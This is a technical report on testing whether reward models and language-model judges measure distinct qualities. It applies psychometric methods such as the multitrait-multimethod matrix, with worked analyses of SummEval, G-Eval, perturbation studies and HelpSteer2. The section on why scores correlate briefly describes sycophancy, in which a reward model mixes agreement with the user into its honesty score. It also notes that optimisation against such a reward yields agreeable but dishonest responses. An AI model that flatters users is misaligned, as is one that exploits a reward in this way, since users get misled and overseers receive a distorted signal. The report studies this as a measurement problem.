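# Testing whether a reward model measures one construct or several entangled ones

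## What a reward score is supposed to measure, and how psychologists test such claims

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on human preferences or ratings, then use its scores to train another model or to pick among that model's outputs. A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare responses, usually against written criteria. This report calls both "evaluators" where the difference does not matter. People read the scores as measures of helpfulness, honesty or quality. Nobody can observe those attributes directly, and a score may instead reflect something that often accompanies them, such as length, fluency, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and AI researchers have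 begun to borrow the methods psychologists developed for it in the 1950s.

### How an evaluator arrives at a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard training method from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that someone prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

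$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic, or sigmoid, function of the score difference, written $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$. If the scores are equal, item $i$ has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its final hidden state, the network's internal representation of the whole text. The layer converts that representation into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

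$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

Only the difference between the two scores appears here, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise notes that differences in reward predict preferences, while the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's. An analyst who pools responses to many prompts to correlate reward scores with something else should first subtract each prompt's average score, or the correlation will partly reflect these arbitrary differences between prompts.

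The formula also contains no term for honesty, helpfulness or any other named quality. Training teaches the network to score answers using whatever features help predict the annotators' choices. If annotators chose longer answers because those answers were more complete, a network that adds a little to the score for each extra paragraph lowers its loss, even if it has learned nothing about completeness.

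Some datasets contain ratings, say from 1 to 5, instead of choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often convert these ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated response as the chosen one, and discard the size of the gap. Meta's Llama 2 team kept the gap by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid (a 5 against a 2 gives a margin of 3), which pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Developers can also train a network to predict the ratings themselves, and one network can predict a separate rating for each attribute that annotators rated. For problems with a checkable answer, the label may be "correct" or "incorrect", and the model trains on individual responses instead of pairs.

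A language model used as a judge needs no preference data of its own. It follows written instructions and returns a verdict in text. The prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that helped to establish the practice, instructs the model to compare two responses impartially, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model is told to disregard length and order of presentation, and to give a short explanation before choosing one response or declaring a tie. The prompt therefore names the intended attributes, which the Bradley-Terry loss never does, but the verdict may not follow them. For example, the instruction to disregard length is evidence that the prompt's writers worried about length, but not that the model disregards it.

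The two kinds of evaluator are less distinct than they used to be. *RRC* (2026) divides mainstream reward models into discriminative ones, which return a number directly, and generative ones, which developers train to produce a reward signal through written text.

Developers use reward models mainly in and around training. They sample several responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling), or they use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which repeatedly updates a model towards responses that score well. Language-model judges evaluate responses in chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and many developers also use them to create preference data. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a further use, in which a language model generates a rubric, or checklist of criteria, that supplies the reward for training.

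The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) presents four responses to most prompts, only one of them correct, and counts how often the correct one gets the top score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time on these prompts. High accuracy does not show why the correct response scored highest. If the correct responses in a benchmark also happened to be more fluent, a model that scored only fluency would do very well.

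### Constructs and reliability

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists terms for distinguishing a test score from what people say it measures. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For a reward model, the attribute belongs to responses instead of people, but the same reasoning applies.

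"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test X whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. A researcher who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs other kinds of evidence, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. It helps if X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (.45 in the example). It helps just as much if X is unrelated to social class and vocational aims, since a test of ambition should correlate with those. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices is enough if prediction is the only goal, but calling its output an honesty score requires these other kinds of evidence.

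Checking the score against human ratings of honesty is not enough, because each rating is also a fallible sample of the construct. To illustrate this, Cronbach and Meehl imagine validating a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, then learning that one psychiatrist had rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Construct validation is needed when no available criterion is fully adequate, which is normally the case for honesty or helpfulness.

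Cronbach and Meehl also treated validity as a quantity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (.40 squared) of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation applies to an honesty score and response length, provided that honesty and length are unrelated in the tested responses.

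The score first has to be repeatable. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, and researchers commonly estimate it by measuring twice and correlating the results. With AI evaluators, the hard part is deciding what counts as measuring twice. A reward model returns the same number each time it processes the same text, and a judge at temperature 0, the setting that suppresses random sampling, nearly does, so rerunning either on the same text reveals almost nothing. A more informative repetition changes something that should not affect the score, such as the wording of the judge's instructions or the random seed used to train the reward model.

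Another weakness of reliability coefficients is that they depend on how widely the judged responses differ in quality. In a small experiment in Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged constructed answers to science questions against ten-item checklists. For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a standard coefficient for the consistency of yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true labels, which contain no judging error. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflected a property of the answers, not the judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers differed in quality. When responses are all about equally good, there is little real variation to detect, and even a small amount of error is large by comparison.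 An evaluator's reliability coefficient is hard to interpret without a description of the responses used to compute it.

High reliability does not establish validity either, since an evaluator can measure the wrong thing very consistently.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity, which they called convergent validity, is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. They added a requirement that earlier work had often neglected, discriminant validity, which means that a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of different constructs. For example, if a test of social intelligence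 correlates as highly with a vocabulary test as with other tests of social intelligence, its name is not justified.

The second requirement is needed because every score reflects both a trait and a method. A questionnaire score, for example, depends partly on the trait and partly on the respondent's habits with questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske called the method's contribution "method variance." Detecting it requires more than one trait and more than one method. In 1920, Edward Thorndike had noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. He thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a halo effect in the ratings. The figure probably was too high, but a single correlation can't prove it, because good voices and intelligence might really go together.

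Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to put all the correlations into one table. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, credits the table with giving researchers a procedure they could actually carry out, where Cronbach and Meehl's theory had supplied none. It comes with four criteria:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
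2. Each such correlation should be higher than the correlations between either measure and a different trait measured by a different method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods one uses.

The first criterion concerns convergence, and the others concern discrimination. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) still build on these criteria in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They object that the original version has no formal significance tests and uses raw correlations, which mix measurement error with real relationships. Later statisticians have addressed these problems with models that estimate trait and method variance as unobserved variables.

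The table below shows invented numbers for a reward model with two outputs, one for honesty and one for agreeableness, meaning how far a response accommodates the user. Human raters score the same responses on both attributes. The reliabilities, in parentheses on the diagonal, hypothetically come from two training runs of the reward model and two separate panels of raters.

A version that passes (invented numbers):

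| | Reward model: honesty | Reward model: agreeableness | Humans: honesty | Humans: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: honesty | (.90) | | | |
| Reward model: agreeableness | .30 | (.90) | | |
| Humans: honesty | .65 | .20 | (.80) | |
| Humans: agreeableness | .15 | .60 | .25 | (.80) |

The reward model's scores correlate with the human ratings at .65 for honesty and .60 for agreeableness. Both correlations are far above those between one attribute scored by the reward model and the other rated by humans (.20 and .15). They are also above the correlations between the two attributes within the reward model (.30) and within the human ratings (.25). The fourth criterion can't be applied here, because two attributes have only one relationship between them and a pattern needs at least three.

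A version that fails (invented numbers):

| | Reward model: honesty | Reward model: agreeableness | Humans: honesty | Humans: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: honesty | (.90) | | | |
| Reward model: agreeableness | .85 | (.90) | | |
| Humans: honesty | .40 | .35 | (.80) | |
| Humans: agreeableness | .55 | .60 | .25 | (.80) |

The honesty score in the table is effectively a second, slightly worse measure of agreeableness. It correlates at .55 with human ratings of agreeableness but only .40 with human ratings of honesty. It also correlates at .85 with the reward model's agreeableness score, nearly as high as either score correlates with itself across training runs. The agreeableness score does better, correlating at .60 with human ratings of agreeableness and only .35 with human ratings of honesty. A developer who reported only the .40 correlation for honesty would appear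 to have a reasonable result.

An ordinary reward model returns one number, which is not enough to fill in a table like this. Researchers can still test whether that number correlates more strongly with human ratings of honesty than with human ratings of agreeableness. But without a separate model score for each attribute, they cannot calculate how the two correlate within the model.

Failures of this kind were common in the data that Campbell and Fiske collected. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, with reliabilities of .82 and .80, but peer-rated honesty correlated only .12 with honesty on the word-association test. The children apparently rated each classmate on every trait according to their overall opinion of that classmate.

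*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings from benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed about as well as rankings from benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, agreement depended more on a shared design, such as the same scoring format, than on a shared concept. The ranking on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. The logic is the same as Campbell and Fiske's, although these correlations are across models, whereas an audit of an evaluator correlates scores across responses.

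Two judges built on similar language models are a poor pair of methods, because they may share the biases that the comparison should expose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its primary standard because language-model judges may have biases that correlate with those of the models they rate. The choice of traits matters as much as the choice of methods. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a trait can be shown to be distinct only from the other traits in the table. The passing matrix above separates honesty from agreeableness, but it doesn't test whether the honesty score follows response length.

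### Correcting for noise

Random error pulls correlations towards zero. If two scores are noisy, they will correlate weakly even when the underlying attributes are closely related, and an auditor might mistake noise for discriminant validity. The standard remedy is the correction for attenuation. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}.$$

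Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the reward model's two outputs in the failing matrix from .85 to .85/√(.90 × .90) = .94. For the schoolchildren, it raises the correlation between peer-rated courtesy and honesty from .74 to .91. The word-association test of honesty had a reliability of only .38, so noise explains some of its disagreement with the peer ratings, but the correction raises their correlation from .12 to no more than .22.

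The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent of each other and of the attributes themselves. Campbell and Fiske held that this is roughly true of scores from different methods but not of scores from the same method. A judge that scores honesty and agreeableness in the same pass may misread a response once and get both scores wrong in the same direction. If two attributes truly correlate at .50 and each is scored with a reliability of .80, independent errors would give an observed correlation of .40, which the formula would correctly adjust to .50. If the errors instead correlate at .60, the observed correlation is .52, and the formula gives .65. So the correction is least trustworthy for two scores from the same evaluator, which is where an auditor most wants to use it. The problem Zhu described also applies here, because a reliability from one set of responses does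 not fit a correlation from another set with more or less spread.

Factor analysis uses the same table to look for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would together reproduce all the correlations. If a judge scores responses on five criteria and a single factor accounts for nearly everything the five have in common, then the five scores carry little more information than one overall grade. Each criterion's loading measures how closely it follows the factor. The analysis cannot establish what the factor represents. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor made up 61% of the systematic variance, question format a little over 20%, and subject matter a little over 11%. The general factor could have been real competence, since people learn both subjects in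 workshops. It could equally have been skill at multiple-choice tests, since both formats used them. Campbell and Fiske considered it uninterpretable until someone added methods and traits that differed more. Similarly, a dominant factor in a judge's scores may be true overall quality or the judge's general impression.

### Three reasons why two scores correlate

Suppose an evaluator's scores for honesty and agreeableness correlate at .60 over several hundred chatbot responses. Three quite different situations would produce that number.

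The attributes may be correlated in the responses themselves. If most of the users in the sample are right about most things, an honest response will usually agree with them, so even a flawless evaluator would give correlated scores for honesty and agreement. Psychologists call this true halo, although it involves no mistake by the evaluator.

The definitions may overlap. A rubric might define honesty to include "acknowledges the user's perspective" and then count it again under agreeableness. Campbell and Fiske found a personality inventory that scored the same question on several scales, and noted that this inflated the correlations between those scales. They advised writing more questions and scoring each on only one scale. The overlap is in the definitions, so even an evaluator that applied them perfectly would reproduce it.

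Alternatively, the evaluator may mix the attributes. It may form something like an overall impression that affects every score, which is the usual meaning of a halo effect, or one attribute may affect the score for another, as when praise for the user raises the honesty score. The study of sycophancy in reward models centers on cases where agreement with the user affects other scores in this way.

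Only the mixing is a fault in the evaluator, and treating the other two as faults does harm. For example, if honesty and agreeableness are actually correlated in a set of responses, forcing their scores to be uncorrelated adds error to at least one of the scores.

Even with human raters, it is difficult to tell from correlations alone whether two attributes really go together or a halo effect links their ratings. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* notes that some natural correlation between ratings is to be expected without any halo, and that separating the two is hard. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes a similar point about essay scores, where the raw correlations between traits mostly reflect abilities that do go together. In an experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, subjects watched and rated sets of videotapes in which the real attributes were correlated to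 very different degrees. These differences had only a small effect on how strongly the ratings correlated, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. If the same holds for other raters, a high correlation between two scores is weak evidence about whether the attributes themselves go together.

One case can also turn into another. A confound is a property that varies with the construct in the data and can stand in for it. If honest responses in the training data were usually also agreeable, a reward model may have learned to use agreeableness as its signal for honesty. This does no visible damage on similar responses, but it shows when a user is wrong and an honest response would disagree. Optimisation can also produce responses that are agreeable but not honest, because training against this reward favours agreeableness whether or not the response is honest.

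Scoring the same responses with a second method helps narrow down the possible explanations for a high correlation. In the failing matrix above, honesty and agreeableness correlate at .85 in the reward model's scores but only .25 in the human ratings. If the human raters used the same definitions, neither the responses nor the definitions can easily explain the gap, and the most likely explanation is that the reward model mixes the two constructs. This inference depends on the quality of the human ratings, which may also have halo effects.

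Having the evaluator assess one criterion at a time can also reduce halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this by default, following earlier recommendations. Separate assessment keeps one score from influencing the next, but a general impression of the response can still influence every score, because the judge processes the whole response each time.

Experiments give more direct evidence than correlations. An experimenter can write a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute, and see which scores change. If adding a compliment raises the honesty score while every factual claim stays the same, the score depends on something other than honesty, whether or not honesty and agreeableness are correlated in ordinary responses. Cronbach and Meehl ranked experimental intervention above repeating a test, and one of their examples, from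 the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, was coaching. The test was measuring something real if coaching improves pupils' thinking in school as well as their scores, but it was a poor measure of intellectual functioning if only the scores rise. Training a language model against a reward model is coaching on a very large scale, so researchers can also check whether it improves anything besides the score.

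## Summary quality: experts and a language-model judge in one correlation table

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, used Campbell and Fiske's matrix to test scores for machine-written news summaries. They found that two of the four criteria overlapped heavily in the human ratings that researchers treat as the standard. A judge built on GPT-4 separated the criteria less well than the human experts did. That judge is now several generations old, but the analysis is easy to repeat on a newer one.

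### The ratings

The ratings come from a dataset called SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Three people who had written about summarization scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: do the sentences build into a well-organised whole?
- Consistency: does the article support every statement in the summary?
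- Fluency: are the individual sentences well formed?
- Relevance: does the summary select the important content and leave out the rest?

Xiao and colleagues analysed the scores for 1,700 summaries from 17 summarization systems. The criteria are distinct in principle. For example, a summary can be well organised and still be about a minor detail.

After the first round, the experts' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In a second round, they rechecked the scores on which they differed most and could see one another's first scores. Alpha rose to .71. Agreement among the three experts is weaker evidence of validity than it looks, because they followed the same instructions and revised their scores in view of each other's, whereas Campbell and Fiske asked for very different methods.

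### The experts' matrix

Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a method and each criterion as a trait. For each expert and criterion, they averaged each of the 17 systems' scores over the 100 articles, then correlated the resulting sets of averages using Kendall's tau. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. A tau of .70 means that the rankings agree on 85% of the pairs.

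The full matrix has 12 rows. This is the part for coherence and relevance:

| | Coherence, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 2 | Coherence, expert 3 | Relevance, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 2 | Relevance, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | (.96) | | | | | |
| Coherence, expert 2 | .79 | (.98) | | | | |
| Coherence, expert 3 | .69 | .81 | (.95) | | | |
| Relevance, expert 1 | .71 | .74 | .60 | (.92) | | |
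| Relevance, expert 2 | .56 | .65 | .60 | .79 | (.98) | |
| Relevance, expert 3 | .72 | .66 | .65 | .78 | .72 | (.91) |

The reliabilities in parentheses measure how much a system's average depends on which articles were in the test, not whether another expert would agree. They are high because 100 articles are enough for a stable average.

Coherence easily meets Campbell and Fiske's requirement of convergence, since the experts' coherence rankings correlate at .69 to .81. Discrimination is much weaker, because coherence and relevance scores from the same expert correlate at .65 to .71, nearly as high as two experts' scores for coherence. Expert 1's coherence scores even correlate more strongly with expert 3's relevance scores (.72) than with expert 3's coherence scores (.69).

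Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts' coherence and relevance scores reflect the same underlying characteristic. If each expert had a private overall impression that affected both scores, the two should correlate more strongly within one expert than between two. But the average correlation is .67 when both scores come from the same expert and .65 when they come from different experts, so private impressions can explain very little of the overlap. Either the systems that organise a summary well also tend to select the right content, or the three experts shared an understanding of the criteria that blurred the distinction between coherence and relevance. Fabbri and colleagues' averages give the first explanation some support, because the large pretrained models BART, T5 and Pegasus scored near the top on both.

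Fluency does worse than either. The experts' fluency scores correlate with each other at only .40 to .63, and expert 1's fluency scores correlate more strongly with expert 2's relevance scores (.74) than with expert 2's fluency scores (.53). This is partly due to the restricted spread that Zhu described. Thirteen of the 17 systems have average fluency scores between 4.74 and 4.94, so their order depends on tiny differences.

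### Why a four-factor model can fit and the criteria still overlap

Xiao and colleagues next ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which scores may reflect which factor. They allowed each expert's coherence ratings to reflect only a coherence factor and did the same for the other three criteria, so four factors had to account for 12 sets of ratings.

The model fitted very well. Its comparative fit index, which measures improvement over a model with no correlations and has a maximum of 1, was .999. Its root mean square error of approximation, which measures the remaining misfit and which researchers usually want below .05, was .047. But the coherence and relevance factors correlated at .86, and the other pairs of factors at .51 to .68.

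These results are compatible because the model does not constrain the correlations between factors. Fit indices measure how well a model reproduces the observed relationships among the ratings, and a four-factor model can fit equally well whether two of its factors correlate at .86 or .10. Merging coherence and relevance into one factor and measuring how much worse the model fits would be a more informative test, but Xiao and colleagues do not report one.

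The loadings show how little the separation may matter in practice. Expert 1's relevance ratings load .79 on the relevance factor and expert 3's load .64, so the model implies a correlation between them of

$$.79 \times .64 = .51.$$

Expert 2's coherence ratings load .88 on the coherence factor. The model implies that they correlate with expert 1's relevance ratings at

$$.88 \times .86 \times .79 = .60.$$

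In a model that has a separate factor for each criterion and fits almost perfectly, another expert's *coherence* ratings predict expert 1's relevance ratings better than expert 3's relevance ratings do.

### G-Eval: a judge that separates the criteria less well

Xiao and colleagues tested 16 kinds of automatic metric, including G-Eval, which prompts a language model to score a text on one criterion at a time, using a definition and a list of evaluation steps. The table shows how G-Eval's scores, with GPT-4 as the model, correlated with the experts' scores across the 17 systems. The experts' scores are factor scores, which combine the three experts' ratings on a criterion.

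| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Experts: coherence | Experts: consistency | Experts: fluency | Experts: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .65 | .62 | .75 | .75 |
| Consistency | .46 | .72 | .47 | .65 |
| Fluency | .65 | .50 | .60 | .72 |
| Relevance | .60 | .63 | .71 | .76 |

G-Eval's coherence score correlated at .65 with expert coherence, but at .75 with both expert fluency and expert relevance. Its fluency score also correlated most strongly with a different criterion, relevance. The consistency and relevance scores each correlated most strongly with their own criterion, although the relevance score correlated almost as strongly with fluency.

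G-Eval's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at .90, compared with .69 for the experts' scores. Across all six pairs of criteria, the average correlation was .71 for G-Eval and just over .50 for the experts. G-Eval's scores for two *different* criteria therefore correlated slightly more strongly, on average, than G-Eval's and the experts' scores for the same criterion (.68).

Some of the .90 correlation may come from the instructions. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full a coherence prompt in G-Eval's format. The prompt includes an instruction to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, which is close to the definition of relevance.

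SummaQA, a much cruder metric than G-Eval, discriminated better between aspects of summary quality. It checks whether a question-answering model can fill in names missing from the article by reading the summary. It responded only to consistency, so Xiao and colleagues considered it the more desirable measure of consistency, even though G-Eval's consistency score correlated slightly better with the experts' ratings.

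The matrix does not include a measure of copying. Fabbri and colleagues found that systems that copied longer passages from the article ranked higher on consistency (tau of .65). Copied sentences are usually consistent with their source, so a judge that rewarded copying could be mistaken for one that measured consistency.

### How little 17 systems can settle

The difference between .65 and .75 looks substantial, but it amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems. An approximate formula in Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Kendall's tau:

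$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(\tau) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{.437}{n-4}}\right).$$

With $n = 17$, the interval is .39 to .81 for a tau of .65 and .55 to .87 for a tau of .75. Even these are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, which summarization data rarely have. When Deutsch and colleagues tested the Pearson version on SummEval, its 95% intervals contained the correlation for a fresh set of systems and articles only 87% of the time. Their preferred method, which resamples both systems and articles, gave an interval from −.09 to .84 for ROUGE-2, a standard metric based on shared word pairs.

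Overlapping intervals do not prove that two correlations are equal, particularly when both involve the same G-Eval scores. A proper test would resample the data and recompute the difference each time. Xiao and colleagues do not report such a test, so the claim that G-Eval's coherence score correlates more highly with fluency than with coherence is weakly supported. The more general claim has stronger support, since five of the six pairs of criteria correlate more highly within G-Eval than within the expert scores, although all six pairs come from the same 17 systems.

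The correlation between coherence and relevance, recomputed from Fabbri and colleagues' published averages, is .69. It rises to .79 without GPT-2, which ranked seventh on coherence but second to last on relevance. The experts' apparent ability to tell the two criteria apart therefore depends heavily on this one unusual model, whose summaries were orderly but covered the wrong things.

Correlations across systems may not hold for individual responses. Averaging over 100 articles removes the strengths and weaknesses of individual summaries and leaves the differences between systems. Stronger systems tend to be better at most things, which raises the correlations between criteria. Averaging can also make a metric look more accurate than it is on individual summaries. In Deutsch and colleagues' data, ROUGE-1 (shared single words) correlated with human relevance ratings at about .6 across systems,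 but only about .3 when they compared summaries of the same article and averaged the results. The within-article comparison is closer to how a reward model is used, since training relies on it to choose between responses to one prompt. A judge's criteria might be inseparable across systems but separable within a prompt, or the reverse, and the system-level matrix can't show which.

### Damaging one aspect at a time

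Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, similarly found that the criteria correlated more highly in GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval than in the experts' scores. They then tested the judge by experiment, which avoids the worry that the criteria correlate only because good systems are good at everything.

Hu and colleagues took 1,000 texts (news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) that scored close to 5 on every criterion. They damaged each text in 18 ways, each aimed at one aspect. In one summary, for instance, Josh has heard that other tablets are better than Apple's and that he can get a Samsung more cheaply. In the "conflicting fact" version, Apple is the best brand and he should avoid Samsung. Another version keeps the facts but misspells several words. The judge scored every version on 11 criteria. Hu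 and colleagues checked whether scores fell on the criteria relevant to the damage (a directional test) and stayed the same on the others (an invariance test).

Some criteria include others (fluency includes grammaticality, for example), so the researchers arranged all 11 criteria in a tree to decide which scores each kind of damage should affect. They also recruited 40 annotators to check these expectations on a sample. With the most detailed definitions, the annotators' judgments matched the expectations 94.4% of the time.

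The table gives GPT-3.5's average drop in score, on a five-point scale, for four of the 18 kinds of damage:

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
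| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although the definition given to the judge included an instruction to ignore content and meaning. Spelling mistakes had a smaller effect on the non-contradiction score (1.22 points). A correlation could not have revealed this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

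The problem is worse in the coherence column. Putting sentences in the wrong order directly damages coherence, yet it lowered the coherence score by only 0.15, while a factual conflict lowered it by 2.91. Added details mostly affected the scores they should have affected. So GPT-3.5's scores did not all reflect one general impression, but certain faults, above all contradictions, affected every score.

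GPT-4 passed more of the directional tests but did worse on invariance, and its scores changed particularly strongly in response to grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both. Rewriting the definitions made little difference, and the scores still converged when the prompt contained no criterion. Hu and colleagues also told the judge to use only the stated criterion, had it list the relevant faults before scoring, and had it check its evaluation for irrelevant considerations, but none of these changes generally helped much.

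The sizes of the drops should be interpreted with some caution. A "conflicting fact" rewrite often changes several claims at once, so it may damage the text more than adding a few details does. GPT-4 also wrote most of the damaged texts and was one of the judges. But neither problem explains why a false statement in correct English would lose nearly three points for grammar.

A model can also easily pass an invariance test by not reacting to anything. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) applied the same pair of tests to a language model that reviewed scientific papers. Weakening a paper's contribution lowered its contribution score by an average of only 0.03 on a four-point scale. The other scores also barely changed, but since the contribution score hardly responded, their stability is not evidence that the model can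 tell the criteria apart.

### Newer judges

The judges in both studies date from 2023, and later work has repeated only parts of the tests. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small language models' scores with SummEval's human ratings. Its strongest judge, Phi-4, reached rank correlations of .62 for coherence and .42 for fluency. Each correlation is between scores for the same criterion, so it tests convergence but not discrimination.

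*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept a medical conversation and the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should also reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria and may have gotten some wrong, though the researchers checked a selection by hand. The result fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the wording of a criterion has a limited effect on judges' verdicts.

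Haldar and colleagues come closest to repeating the SummEval matrix. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, score 1,600 of the summaries, using a separate prompt for each criterion. They then measured agreement between each judge's own scores on different criteria. Averaged over the six pairs of criteria, Krippendorff's alpha was .10 for Gemma, .06 for Qwen, .05 for the experts and .45 for crowd workers who had rated the same summaries. On this measure, the newer judges separate the criteria about as sharply as experts do. But they group the criteria differently. Alpha between consistency and fluency was .43 for the experts and −.42 for Gemma.

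Alpha also falls when two sets of scores have different averages. Suppose a judge gives four summaries 5, 5, 4 and 4 for relevance, and 3, 3, 2 and 2 for fluency. The two sets of scores rank the summaries identically, so one of them is redundant, yet alpha is −.40. Something similar happened with fluency. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time. Its alpha with the experts was −.38, even though its scores had a modest positive rank correlation with theirs (.25). Gemma's and Qwen's low average alphas could therefore mean that they distinguish the criteria, or only that they give some criteria lower scores than others.

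Haldar and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, to find those that distinguish summaries the experts rated highly from those they rated poorly. For a single criterion, two halves of the data gave largely the same features (an overlap of .86 for Gemma and .83 for Qwen). Features for two different criteria overlapped less (.62 and .40). This comparison does not depend on how harshly a judge marks, but it uses the experts' ratings to select the features, and those ratings differ from one criterion to the next. The selected features could therefore differ even if the judge responded to all four prompts in the same way.

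## HelpSteer2: when the human ratings are already entangled

The SummEval experts' scores for coherence and relevance overlapped, and no model was involved in producing them. A reward model trained on human ratings learns any such overlap. In HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2024 for training reward models, the ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at .943, so a model that predicted both perfectly would give nearly the same score for each.

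### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe 10,681 prompts with two responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and NVIDIA's own language models wrote most of the responses. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

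- Helpfulness: how useful is the response overall?
- Correctness: is it free of factual mistakes, and does it cover everything the prompt asked for?
- Coherence: is it clear, consistent and free of repetition?
- Complexity: how sophisticated is the language?
- Verbosity: how wordy is it, given what the prompt called for?

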